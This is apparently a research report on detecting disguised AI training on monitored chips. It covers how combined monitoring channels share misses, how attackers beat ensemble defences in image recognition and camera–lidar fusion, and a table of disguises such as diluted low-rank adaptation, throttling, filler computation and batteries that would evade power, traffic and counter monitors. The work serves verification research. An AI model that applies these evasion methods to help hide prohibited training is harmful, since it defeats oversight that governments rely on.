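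The combined classifier most often confused transformers with diffusion models, which Motta attributes to the transformer-style blocks in diffusion models. On a newer processor, the RTX 5070, the overall score was 0.91, but the score for diffusion models was only 0.70. Adding a second signal did little to separate workloads with similar computations, and an operator disguising training tries to create that similarity.

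Neither signal in the thesis is one of the three channels, and the classifier doesn't separate training from inference. But the thesis's result does fit the mixed result from Nvidia's link between processors, where adding traffic counters to timing helped on one machine and slightly hurt on another. Without an adversary, a second signal tends to help, but how much depends on how much room for improvement the better signal leaves.

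### Three meanings of independence

The case for combining several channels usually rests on their being independent, a word that gave engineers trouble long before anyone applied it to AI. Safety-critical systems sometimes run several versions of the same program so that if one fails, another can take over. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recall that early writers on the method had "independent" teams build "independent" versions in the hope that these would fail "independently". Only the last use, about failure, has a formal definition, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Claims about monitoring AI chips mix three meanings of the word that differ just as much.

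**Unrelated noise.** Once the workload is fixed, random errors in one sensor may be unrelated to errors in another. Electrical noise in a power meter, for instance, is unrelated to which messages a network tap samples. Averaging works because of this independence. In the bell-curve example, the average of three scores detects 96 per cent of disguised training if their noise is unrelated, but only 70 per cent if the noise in each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Even this kind of independence isn't guaranteed, since a sudden rise in user requests changes power, traffic and utilisation together.

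**Separate tampering.** Two sensors may be independent in the sense that the operator can't corrupt both with one act. The nine on-chip counters are not independent in this way, because their readings all reach the verifier through the same software. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with the 13 root servers that support the internet's naming system. Breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of breaking into one if the attacker has to guess a different password for each, but hardly any extra effort if the attacker finds a back door in software they all use.

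An external meter helps most with this kind of independence. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that even a better classifier cannot detect invented counter values, or a recording of authorised work replayed while a hidden job runs. If the probe belongs to the verifier, the operator has to change the computation itself to disguise it.

The external meter also provides a check on the counters. On Rahman and Tajdari's desktop computer, power at the wall during ordinary workloads was close to 0.97 times the chip's reported power plus 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. An operator who replaced the chip's power reading with a much lower one would therefore create a mismatch with the wall measurement. However, Gargiulo and Kulp expect a probe on each chip to require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

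Two channels are independent in this sense if knowing that one missed a disguised job doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the channels are independent in this way. Three such channels that each miss 20 per cent of disguised jobs would together miss 0.8 per cent.

Independence in this sense can fail even when the other two meanings hold fully. Suppose a power meter and a network tap are both sealed, free of noise and impossible to forge. If the operator finds a schedule for the training run that makes both power and traffic look like inference, the verifier will miss the run in both channels even though the readings are accurate.

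### Why misses coincide

Detectors with unrelated noise usually still have related misses. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for several programs written separately for the same task, and the argument applies to detectors without change.

Let q be the chance that a channel misses a particular workload. Some disguises are harder to detect than others, so q varies from one workload to the next. Suppose two channels have the same q for each workload and their noise is unrelated. The chance that both miss that workload is then q × q. Averaging over all workloads gives

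E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

where E means the average and Var(q) is the variance, a measure of how much q differs between workloads. The first term on the right is the result of simply multiplying the two miss rates. The variance can't be negative, so multiplying can only underestimate the joint misses. It gives the right answer only if every workload is equally hard to detect.

Suppose a channel misses half of the workloads with a chance of 0.9 and the other half with a chance of 0.1. Its overall miss rate is 0.5, and multiplying predicts that two such channels will both miss 0.25. The correct figure is

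½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41

The difference is the variance, 0.16. When the first channel misses a workload, that workload has a 90 per cent chance of being a hard one, so the second channel's chance of missing it rises from 50 to 82 per cent. Each further channel helps less. Three channels jointly miss 36.5 per cent of workloads, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates would give 12.5 per cent. Ten channels still miss 17 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent by multiplication.

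Small variation in the probability of failure between conditions does little harm. Eckhardt and Lee describe two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, both land tails 26 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 25 per cent expected under independence. The harm is greater when failures are rare and concentrated in a few difficult cases. In one of their hypothetical examples, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 uses. A majority vote needs 17 such programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough according to the independence formula.

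In Rahman and Tajdari's held-out test, the counters' miss rate was below 3 per cent for 14 of the 20 families of disguise, but 41 per cent for training at low utilisation and 57 per cent for diluted low-rank adaptation. The average was 7.8 per cent. If a second channel had unrelated noise but the same miss rate for each family, multiplying the two averages would suggest that both channels miss 0.6 per cent. The correct figure is 2.9 per cent, nearly five times as much, because each family's miss rate has to be squared before averaging. Almost nine-tenths of those joint misses would come from the two hardest families.

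Real channels differ, of course, and that is the main argument for using several. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review an extension of the theory in which the two methods have different strengths. If channel A misses a workload with chance a and channel B with chance b, then

joint miss rate = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if workloads that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose channel A misses the first half of the workloads with chance 0.9 and the second half with chance 0.1, while channel B does the reverse. Each channel has an overall miss rate of 0.5, but the chance that both miss is only 0.09, compared with 0.25 if their misses were independent.

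Relying on different physical principles makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Aircraft designers, for example, combine instruments that estimate speed or altitude in different ways. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this makes the sensors less likely to fail together, but they warn that the benefit doesn't extend to mistakes in how the systems process the readings. They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application without measuring it. Power, network traffic and counters are measured in different ways, but the joint miss rate depends on whether they also miss different disguises.

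Littlewood and Strigini apply the same equation to systems that detect intruders in computer networks. They recommend measuring each detector separately for each type of attack, because an overall average hides the weaknesses that matter when choosing a pair. The best single detectors don't necessarily make the best pair, so a designer should look for what they call tailored diversity, where each detector is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

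Their equation averages over the attacks that a system will face, but an adaptive operator chooses which disguise to use, so the worst disguise matters more than the average. In the example where both channels find the same workloads hard, an operator who always uses a hard one escapes both channels 81 per cent of the time, compared with the average of 41 per cent. Where the channels have opposite weaknesses, the operator can escape both at most 9 per cent of the time, whichever workload it chooses. Complementary channels are therefore more valuable against an adaptive operator than against random errors, and channels with a common weakness are less valuable.

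### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The best-known test of independent failure also comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

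Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 tests with joint failures, a tenth of the actual number. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and the researchers' threshold for rejecting independence was 2.33.

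The students hadn't copied from each other, and the shared faults the researchers analysed appeared at both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers when the computer rounds. More than one overlooked a case in which three points lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases, so using it as a backup for the second would not have prevented any of those failures.

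Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment thus contradicts both the claim that diversity is useless and the claim that the chance of programs failing together is the product of their individual failure rates.

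Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs, and a detector of AI training is even less like the programs they tested. Programmers make mistakes by accident, but an operator hiding training looks for the detector's weaknesses. The failure rates are also very different. When individual failures are rare, a little dependence can make joint failures many times more common. If two detectors each miss disguised training about half the time, they can't both miss it much more than twice as often as independence predicts, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the better detector's miss rate.

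### The shared miss on diluted low-rank adaptation

Diluted low-rank adaptation was the hardest disguise to detect in both single-channel studies. The counters missed 57 per cent of it in the held-out test. The current probe missed up to 52 per cent before Gargiulo and Kulp added their rule for finding the optimiser update. If a verifier had used both sensors on the same disguised jobs under the any-channel rule, these two miss rates alone would leave a wide range of possible results.

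| How the misses relate | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 9% | 91% |
| Independent | 30% | 70% |
| Complete overlap | 52% | 48% |

The bottom of the range is 9 per cent because the two miss rates, 57 and 52 per cent, add up to 109, so both sensors must miss at least 9 per cent of the jobs. The top is 52 per cent because the jobs that both sensors miss can't outnumber those the probe misses. Adding the counters to the probe could therefore do anything from leaving the detection rate unchanged to almost doubling it.

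These figures only illustrate the problem, because the two studies differed in hardware, disguises and what the evader knew. The probe's average miss rate could be as low as 12 per cent, which would put the joint miss rate between 0 and 12 per cent. Researchers would have to record the same disguised runs with both sensors at once to measure the real overlap.

There is good reason to expect some overlap. Rahman and Tajdari blame the small number of changed weights and the heavy dilution, as do Gargiulo and Kulp. Changing fewer weights makes the optimiser update shorter, so the probe has less to record. The optimiser also stores fewer extra numbers, so the memory counter shows less. The operator can therefore weaken the evidence in both channels with one choice, even if their noise is unrelated.

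The case for fusion is stronger for training at low utilisation. The counters missed 41 per cent of this family, their second-worst result, but the probe's hardened detector caught every recording of throttled training, a loosely similar disguise. If the two are similar enough, the probe covers one of the counters' two main weaknesses. An operator facing both sensors would then have much more reason to choose diluted low-rank adaptation than low utilisation.

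Littlewood and Strigini show that, for each type of disguise, the joint miss rate is at most that of the better channel, however much the two channels' misses overlap. This limit is roughly zero for low utilisation and 52 per cent for diluted low-rank adaptation. A third channel would lower the 52 per cent limit only if it alone caught diluted low-rank adaptation better than the probe does, and nobody has measured whether a network tap would.

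Improving one channel can lower the limit much faster. With the rule for finding the optimiser update, the probe's hardened detector missed at most 2 per cent of diluted low-rank adaptation. If that figure held against an operator who knew the rule, the counters could add at most two percentage points of detection, and would add false alarms of their own. If the operator found a way around the rule, the limit would rise again, and the gain from combining channels would again depend on how much their misses overlap.

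These limits apply when each channel is classified separately. Classifying all the channels jointly isn't bound by them, because readings that each look normal alone may be impossible in combination. A joint classifier can also do worse than the best single channel if it has learned to give little weight to the one reading that a new disguise leaves unchanged.

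## Why combined weak defences fell together, and whether that carries over

Those calculations use miss rates for disguises that researchers had already built. An adaptive operator can also search for a new disguise that gets past every channel at once. In image recognition, which has the longest record of such searches, attackers have repeatedly beaten combinations of weak defences, meaning defences that an adaptive attacker can defeat individually.

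### One search against every detector

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, the classifier may label a photograph a truck when it still plainly shows a cat. Training a classifier involves calculating how each weight affects the error, then changing the weights to reduce it. The attacker uses much the same method to change the pixels instead, so that the error increases. Many small steps are usually enough to change the label.

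He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, look for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × J(F(x′), y)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the altered image x′ and the original x. J is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier F moves towards a wrong answer, and y is the label the penalty depends on. The constant c sets how much weight a wrong answer gets relative to a small change.

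An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models or detectors, hardly changes this problem. The attacker adds a penalty for each member and minimises the total. If an alarm from any one detector is enough, as under the any-channel rule, the attacker keeps lowering whichever score is highest until every score is below its threshold. Either way, the attacker still runs a single search, although each step takes more computing.

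The search succeeds only if some small alteration fools every member of the combined defence. Even a tiny colour image contains about 3,000 numbers that the attacker can adjust, so there are many possible alterations to try. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the alterations that fool a model fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different models have a significant fraction of this space in common. The paper also describes cases in which alterations built for one model do not fool another, so overlap is common but not certain.

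How well a defence holds up depends largely on what the attacker knows about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. Warren He and colleagues call an attacker who doesn't know about the defence static. Many defences have looked strong because their designers tested them mainly against static attackers.

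### Three combinations that failed

Warren He and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences could produce a strong one. They drew 100 images from each of two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They set aside any that the classifier already got wrong and attacked the rest with full knowledge of the defence.

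The designers of feature squeezing meant its parts to work together. It runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer shades of colour, and on a copy with neighbouring pixels smoothed together, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. Reducing the colours removes faint changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes strong changes to a few, so each should cover the other's weakness. The designers measured an accuracy of 99.74 per cent against static attackers.

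He and colleagues tested another combination only on the MNIST digit dataset. It joined a general classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. If an attacker fooled the general classifier, at least one specialist was supposed to disagree.

He and colleagues assembled the remaining combination themselves from three published detectors. Gong's detector learns to tell original images from altered ones. Metzen's does the same using signals from inside the classifier, and Feinman's measures how unusual the signals in the last hidden layer are. The combination rejected an image if any of the three detectors flagged it.

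The attack defeated all three combinations. It found a working example for every image against feature squeezing and the specialists. The table gives the average distortion, measured as the distance ‖x′ − x‖ with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
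| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | Not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not given | 0.18 |

He et al. describe all these changes as small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.18 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 0.3 per cent of its range. But on MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to shifting each of the 784 pixels by 17 per cent of the range from black to white. The combination made the attacker's task harder on MNIST, but most of the added difficulty came from colour reduction alone.

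In the CIFAR-10 result for feature squeezing, beating the whole combination took less distortion than beating colour reduction alone. This is odd, because an example that beats the combination should normally beat colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction probably missed the smallest change that would have worked. These figures are therefore upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs.

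The test with three detectors is the closest of these tests to a verifier's channels, because different groups had designed the detectors and any one of them could raise the alarm. He et al. also built adversarial examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two.

| Examples built against | Fooled Gong's | Fooled Metzen's | Fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
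| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They suggest that this carry-over explains why the combination added so little, but it can be only part of the reason. Feinman's detector missed nearly everything built against the other two, so it contributed little to the ensemble. But Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about four-fifths of the examples built against Feinman's. An attacker who had prepared for only one detector would often have failed against the three together. The attack that beat the ensemble targeted all three from the start, and needed about 60 per cent more distortion than an attack on an undefended classifier.

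If a verifier records existing disguises with several sensors and finds that the sensors miss different ones, the verifier has learned only about whether disguises that fool one sensor also fool the others. The result suggests that combining sensors helps against operators who designed their disguises for one sensor, but it is little evidence about an operator who designs for the whole set.

### Stronger ensembles and stronger attacks

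Three combinations and a few hundred images don't establish a general rule, and other researchers later proposed ensembles whose members were more deliberately made to differ. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, including three ensembles.

The ensemble based on error-correcting codes gave each model a different way of sorting the ten classes into two groups, then compared the models' answers with the pattern expected for each class. Tramèr and colleagues traced much of its apparent strength to an unstable calculation that disrupted the attacker's gradients. The attack worked once they removed that calculation from the search. EMPIR took a majority vote among one full-precision model and two that stored their numbers less precisely. Tramèr and colleagues averaged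 the three models' outputs and attacked the average.

The remaining ensemble was trained by rewarding its members for disagreeing about the wrong answers. Its designers had reported that it still classified 48 per cent of images correctly under attack, but that attack had stopped searching too early. Larger steps in the search brought the figure down to 26 per cent, more steps to 10 per cent, and repeated attempts to 7 per cent. A different search method then brought it to zero.

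Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "Ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak", though they did not dismiss the underlying ideas altogether. No single attack strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so an attacker had to study each one and tune the attack to it. That work might deter a casual cheat, but a state with a large training programme would have the experts to do it.

A later defence, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, combined predictions from several layers of one model, which looked at noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. A standard package of attacks left it with 62 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had hidden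 the useful gradients from those attacks. To recover them, they replaced the combining step with a plain average during the search for an attack, and averaged over many draws of the random noise.

| Ensemble | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Rewarded disagreement | CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0% |
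| EMPIR | CIFAR-10 | 13.5%, with larger changes allowed | 1.5% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The last two rows come from a corrected version of Zhang and colleagues' report. One of the defence's designers found a programming error in the first version that had allowed changes ten times larger than the defence was meant to withstand. The corrected attack is still severe, but the error shows that attack results need checking as carefully as defence results.

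Later research has qualified this finding but not overturned it. *CARE* (2024) reported that it was still unclear whether ensembles improve robustness in security applications. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detection, attributes the mixed results to differences in the ensemble's members, their diversity, the type of attack and the test procedure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) could not show that any pair of layered safeguards on language models failed independently.

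The rule for combining members also matters. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that process an image through several vision encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers. The weakest encoder limited the robustness of the whole ensemble, so an attacker who corrupts one encoder can spoil the answer. Under the any-channel rule, the evader must instead beat every detector, including the best, which is why the specialists and the three detectors raised the required distortion at all.

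### The case for diverse defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) make the most direct opposing argument in *ATHENA*. They accept that each defence is weak, but argue that a large and varied set of them can still be strong. Each of their weak defences transforms the image, for example by rotating, shifting, compressing or cleaning it, then classifies it with a model trained on images transformed the same way. They used 72 transformations for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100.

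Ensembles that mixed many kinds of transformation generally made fewer errors than ensembles built only from rotations or only from shifts, and adding members usually reduced errors further. A disguise that survives rotating an image may not survive compressing it. The argument for adding a network tap to a power meter is similar.

Combining defences helped less when attackers knew more about them. The best ensembles removed most of the errors in many tests when attackers knew nothing of the defence. With inside knowledge, attackers still faced an error rate 10 to 20 per cent lower than for an undefended model, but there was no benefit on the weakest set of attacks. Each example also took about five times as long to craft and was easier to detect.

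Even that smaller benefit may be overstated, because these informed attackers used a quick method that changes the image in a single step. He et al. had warned that this method can fail where a repeated search succeeds. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) later designed adaptive attacks on ensembles of transformations and found that the ensembles were less robust than expected. ATHENA still makes attacks take longer to craft, even when they succeed.

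Adversarial training has a better record than adding detectors. The defender attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct answer for each altered image. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) combined this method with two-model ensembles and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with a 500-step search.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Two models, ordinary training | 2% |
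| One model, adversarial training | 44% |
| One larger model, adversarial training | 47% |
| Two models, trained separately against attacks, then combined | 47% |
| Two models, trained as one against attacks on both | 52% |

Most of the protection came from adversarial training, and combining the models afterwards added three points. Training them together added eight points, or five when compared with a single model of about the same total size. The members of a four-model ensemble kept between 24 and 44 per cent accuracy when attacked alone, while the ensemble kept about 50 per cent. So a combination can be stronger than its best member against an adaptive attacker if the defender trains the models together. However, the two-model ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95 to 87 per cent.

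*AdROD* (2026), a more recent defence for self-driving cars, also benefits from combining different kinds of variety. Its models differ in both their weights and the functions they compute, and it accepts a detection from any of them. An attack on stop signs succeeded 50 per cent of the time when only the functions differed, 61 per cent when only the weights did, and 20 per cent when both did. Ordinary performance suffered again, with a standard accuracy score of 0.42, compared with 0.48 and 0.54 when the models had only one kind of variety.

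A verifier could train against attacks in the same way, but probably not at the same scale. Grefenstette and colleagues trained for 500,000 rounds of 128 images each, so their models learned from about 64 million freshly attacked images. Rahman and Tajdari's retraining used the same idea with 421 disguised runs, each of which occupied real processors. A verifier with three channels would need to record all three for every disguise.

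### Different sensors, one object

Every model in an image ensemble receives the same picture, while a power meter and a network tap measure different things. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because many combine camera images with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses. Engineers widely assumed that an attacker could not fool both sensors at once, so some fusion rule could always rely on the sensor that still worked.

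Earlier attacks suggested that fooling a camera and lidar together would be hard. Stickers and paint fool a camera but barely affect lidar. Laser pulses can create false lidar readings, but nobody had shown that they could fool the camera's recognition software. Combining the two methods would have required more equipment and precise timing.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, instead looked for one property that affects both sensors, and chose an object's shape. A dent in a traffic cone moves the points that lidar records and alters the pixels in the camera image. With full knowledge of both recognition models, they computed slightly deformed versions of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car. They inserted each object into 100 recorded road scenes.

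An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining their two detection results could have revealed it. The attack succeeded in every scene with the cone and the bench, and in 91 to 97 per cent of scenes with the toy car, depending on the models. It moved points on the objects' surfaces by about 3.4 centimetres on average.

Random dents of similar size hid the traffic cone from both sensors only 8 per cent of the time, but for every scene, a directed search found a shape that did. Someone who tested only randomly damaged cones would have wrongly concluded that camera and lidar seldom fail together. A verifier who tries a few improvised disguises against three channels could make the same mistake.

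The physical evidence is more limited than the digital evidence. Lidar on a real vehicle missed a specially shaped cube in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera with it. They tested the two sensors together on a model road, using a specially shaped cone about one-seventh of normal size. Both sensors missed this cone at 18 of 20 positions, whereas the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of them.

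Later experiments widened the range of attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which one object misled camera, lidar and radar at the same time. It also describes an attack that used only false lidar signals and defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera, which the attack left undisturbed. Combining sensors can also introduce a weakness, because their readings have to be matched in time. In another experiment from the survey, delaying lidar by one frame reduced a measure of detection accuracy by 88.5 per cent.

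There is still little research on fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found only seven that targeted fusion, most of them through a single sensor. They found no defences that take account of whether the sensors agree. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also tests attacks on one sensor at a time and excludes simultaneous attacks. Fusion has failed to protect against a deliberate attacker in several tests, but researchers have hardly explored checking each channel against the others, which is the defence a verifier would most want.

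### What changes when the object is a training run

The attacks on images and on cars relied on similar advantages, which an operator hiding training has to a different extent.

| Advantage | Image ensembles | Camera and lidar | Monitored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing shapes every reading | The image | The object's shape | The workload |
| Freedom to change it | Any pixel, slightly | Any shape that still looks ordinary | Changes that still train the model |
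| Price of a change | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Lost training speed |
| Help in searching | Gradients | Simulated sensors and gradients | Trial runs or a model of the hardware |

The operator has the full advantage described in the first row. The workload determines when chips compute, exchange data and draw power. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) is useful here. It compares attacks that alter a model's input with attacks that alter its internal signals. Altered inputs often fooled other models too, but altered internal signals generally didn't, because each model represents the same input in its own way.

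Forging one channel's readings resembles an attack on internal signals, because false counter values don't change a power meter's readings. Changing the workload resembles an attack on the input, because it affects every channel. The comparison is limited, though, because Gupta and colleagues prove perfect carry-over only for two neural networks that compute exactly the same function, and a power meter and a network tap don't. A workload change could make the readings from one look more like inference and the readings from the other look less like it.

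The operator has much less freedom than an image attacker, because a disguised run still has to produce a trained model, while an altered photograph doesn't have to do anything useful. The operator can't choose a power reading, a traffic pattern and a memory level separately and then find a training run that produces all three. Some combinations may not correspond to any useful run.

Malware writers face a similar restriction, because a disguised program must still work. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker who edits a program to change one feature a detector uses will often unintentionally change others, which they call side-effect features. Despite these constraints, they used a collection of 170,000 Android apps to automatically produce malicious apps that evaded both a leading detector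 and a version hardened against such attacks. Each app took only minutes to produce.

This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that a workload that still has to function is too constrained to disguise. The malware detectors examined a program's contents, and attackers could add harmless code without making the malicious part much less useful. On a monitored chip, however, any harmless work added as a disguise takes time away from training. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, diluting training with inference cut training speed by about half.

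Separate sensors also give the verifier information that an image ensemble can't. In feature squeezing, every copy of the image comes from the same pixels, so the copies add no information. A network tap records message sizes that no analysis of the power signal could fully recover. Cao and colleagues' result shows that extra information isn't enough by itself, since camera and lidar also record different things. But their object only had to keep two recognition models from seeing it as an obstacle, while a disguised run has to look like permitted work and still do the training computation.

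In the image experiments, a person could still recognise the digit, so the misses were classifier errors, and better training can correct some errors of that kind. A disguised workload may instead produce readings that permitted work could equally have produced. No classifier using those sensors could then reliably tell the two apart.

Both kinds of failure may occur in practice. The rule for finding the optimiser update showed that the current probe's trouble with diluted low-rank adaptation came largely from the classifier, but the slow counters may never have captured the update clearly. Image research gives good reason to distrust classifiers, but it can't show whether the evidence of training survives in the readings, which depends on the physics of the chips.

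The search is also harder. A program can instantly calculate how a pixel affects a classifier's answer, but there is no equally exact formula for how a change to a training job affects a rack's power draw. Cao and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because they couldn't drive past thousands of physical cones, so they simulated the sensors in a way that let them calculate gradients. Their search without gradients succeeded only 9 per cent of the time, even with twice as many attempts.

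However, an operator could rehearse a disguise privately, using its own chips and sensors like the verifier's. If each attempt took one 30-second window, a thousand attempts would take one chip just over eight hours. Rehearsing a disguise for a large cluster would take far more hardware, because communication and timing at that scale don't show up on a single chip. The difficulty of finding a disguise therefore protects the verifier better in large runs than in small ones, and better against an operator with few spare chips than against a state.

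### Assuming that the operator knows the detector

Most of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the defence. A monitored state may well have that knowledge too, because the agreement may require the verifier to disclose the detector.

Both sides have reasons to insist that the detector be disclosed. The monitored state will want to know what can set off an alarm, and to confirm that the equipment measures only what the agreement allows and doesn't extract model weights or user data. If nobody outside the verifying government may examine the detector, an accused state can dismiss every alarm as an invention, and other states have little basis for deciding whom to believe. Evidence from a detector that both sides have inspected is more convincing, but the inspection also lets the operator learn what it would have to defeat.

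Updating the detector helps only temporarily, because an operator entitled to inspect the first version will expect to inspect the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likewise argues that, in research, an adaptive attack must take account of any change to the defence.

Secrecy would not offer complete protection either. About 75 per cent of the time, Cao and colleagues' toy cars fooled combinations of models that had not been used to design them. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs misleading objects using only the confidence scores of camera detectors and camera–lidar detectors, without access to the models' internals. A verifier could withhold such scores from the operator, but confronting the operator with an alarm would still reveal something about what the detector can recognise.

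The verifier can publish how the detector works and still keep secret which chips it will examine closely and when, by choosing both at random and at short notice. An operator then can't switch on the disguise only for an inspection, but this does nothing against a disguise that runs all the time. Randomness inside the detector may help even less, since Zhang and colleagues defeated a randomised ensemble by averaging over its random choices.

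Assuming that the evader knows the detector doesn't suit every case. A cloud company checking what its customers do on rented chips doesn't have to show them its classifier and can change it at any time, so results against uninformed evaders are more relevant to it. But a verifier under an international agreement should plan for an operator who has read the code, owns a copy of the sensors and has had time to practise.

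The image and car results suggest that combining three channels gives that operator one problem with more conditions, rather than three separate problems. Tests that attack each channel in turn don't show whether the operator can meet all the conditions at once. This part of the finding carries over to AI training because it depends only on one party controlling the workload and knowing how the verifier will judge it.

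The ease of those attacks does not carry over directly to disguising AI training. Beating He and colleagues' three detectors took about 60 per cent more distortion than beating an undefended classifier, but the extra distortion was no real disadvantage to the attacker. Suppose a disguise for one channel reduces training speed by 40 per cent, and disguising all three raises that loss by the same proportion, to 64 per cent. A 100-day job would then take 278 days instead of 167. A combination that the attacker always beats eventually would count as a failure in image recognition, but it could still delay a prohibited training run by months.

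## What hiding in one channel does to the others

That example depends on hiding from three channels being harder than hiding from one. This is true only if a disguise built for one channel leaves the evidence in the others intact or creates new evidence there. The table compares six kinds of disguise. "Measured" effects come from real hardware and "simulated" ones from a computer model. "Inferred" effects follow from how the disguise works, but nobody appears to have recorded them.

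| Disguise | Power | Network traffic | On-chip counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Idle gaps blur the rhythm slightly at the facility meter (simulated) | Fewer gradient exchanges per hour (inferred) | Utilisation or clock speed falls, and the detector often misses low-utilisation training (measured) |
| Mixing with inference | Weaker rhythm, still detectable at half the load (simulated) | Gradients become a smaller share of the traffic (inferred) | Weaker training pattern, often missed with low-rank adaptation (measured) |
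| Varying the work per step | Smeared rhythm, missed in up to 73% of five-minute windows (simulated) | Same exchanges at irregular intervals (inferred) | Similar levels with irregular timing (inferred) |
| Filler computation | Dips disappear (measured) | No change (inferred) | Steadier power and utilisation, busier link to the host (inferred) |
| Battery or capacitors | Nearly flat upstream, unchanged near the chips (measured) | No change (inferred) | No change (inferred) |
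| Communicating less often | Groups of chips fall out of step, so their swings partly cancel (inferred) | Up to 500 times less between groups (measured) | Little change (inferred) |

Only one cell in the network column is based on measurements, and the engineers who made them were trying to train over slow connections, not to hide training. No published experiment seems to have recorded power, traffic and on-chip counters together during one disguised run, so the rows combine results from different machines and models.

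### Following the rhythm in facility power

The simulated results come from Kimpson and colleagues, who designed a detector for a meter at the facility's power input. Companies keep facility-scale power recordings private, so the researchers simulated them. In each simulated facility, one large job uses 90 per cent of the computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector uses five minutes of readings to classify the large job as training or inference.

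The training cadence appears as a peak in the power signal's frequency spectrum. A simple test for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs. But a drift of about a tenth of a beat per second cut the test's detection rate to 59 per cent.

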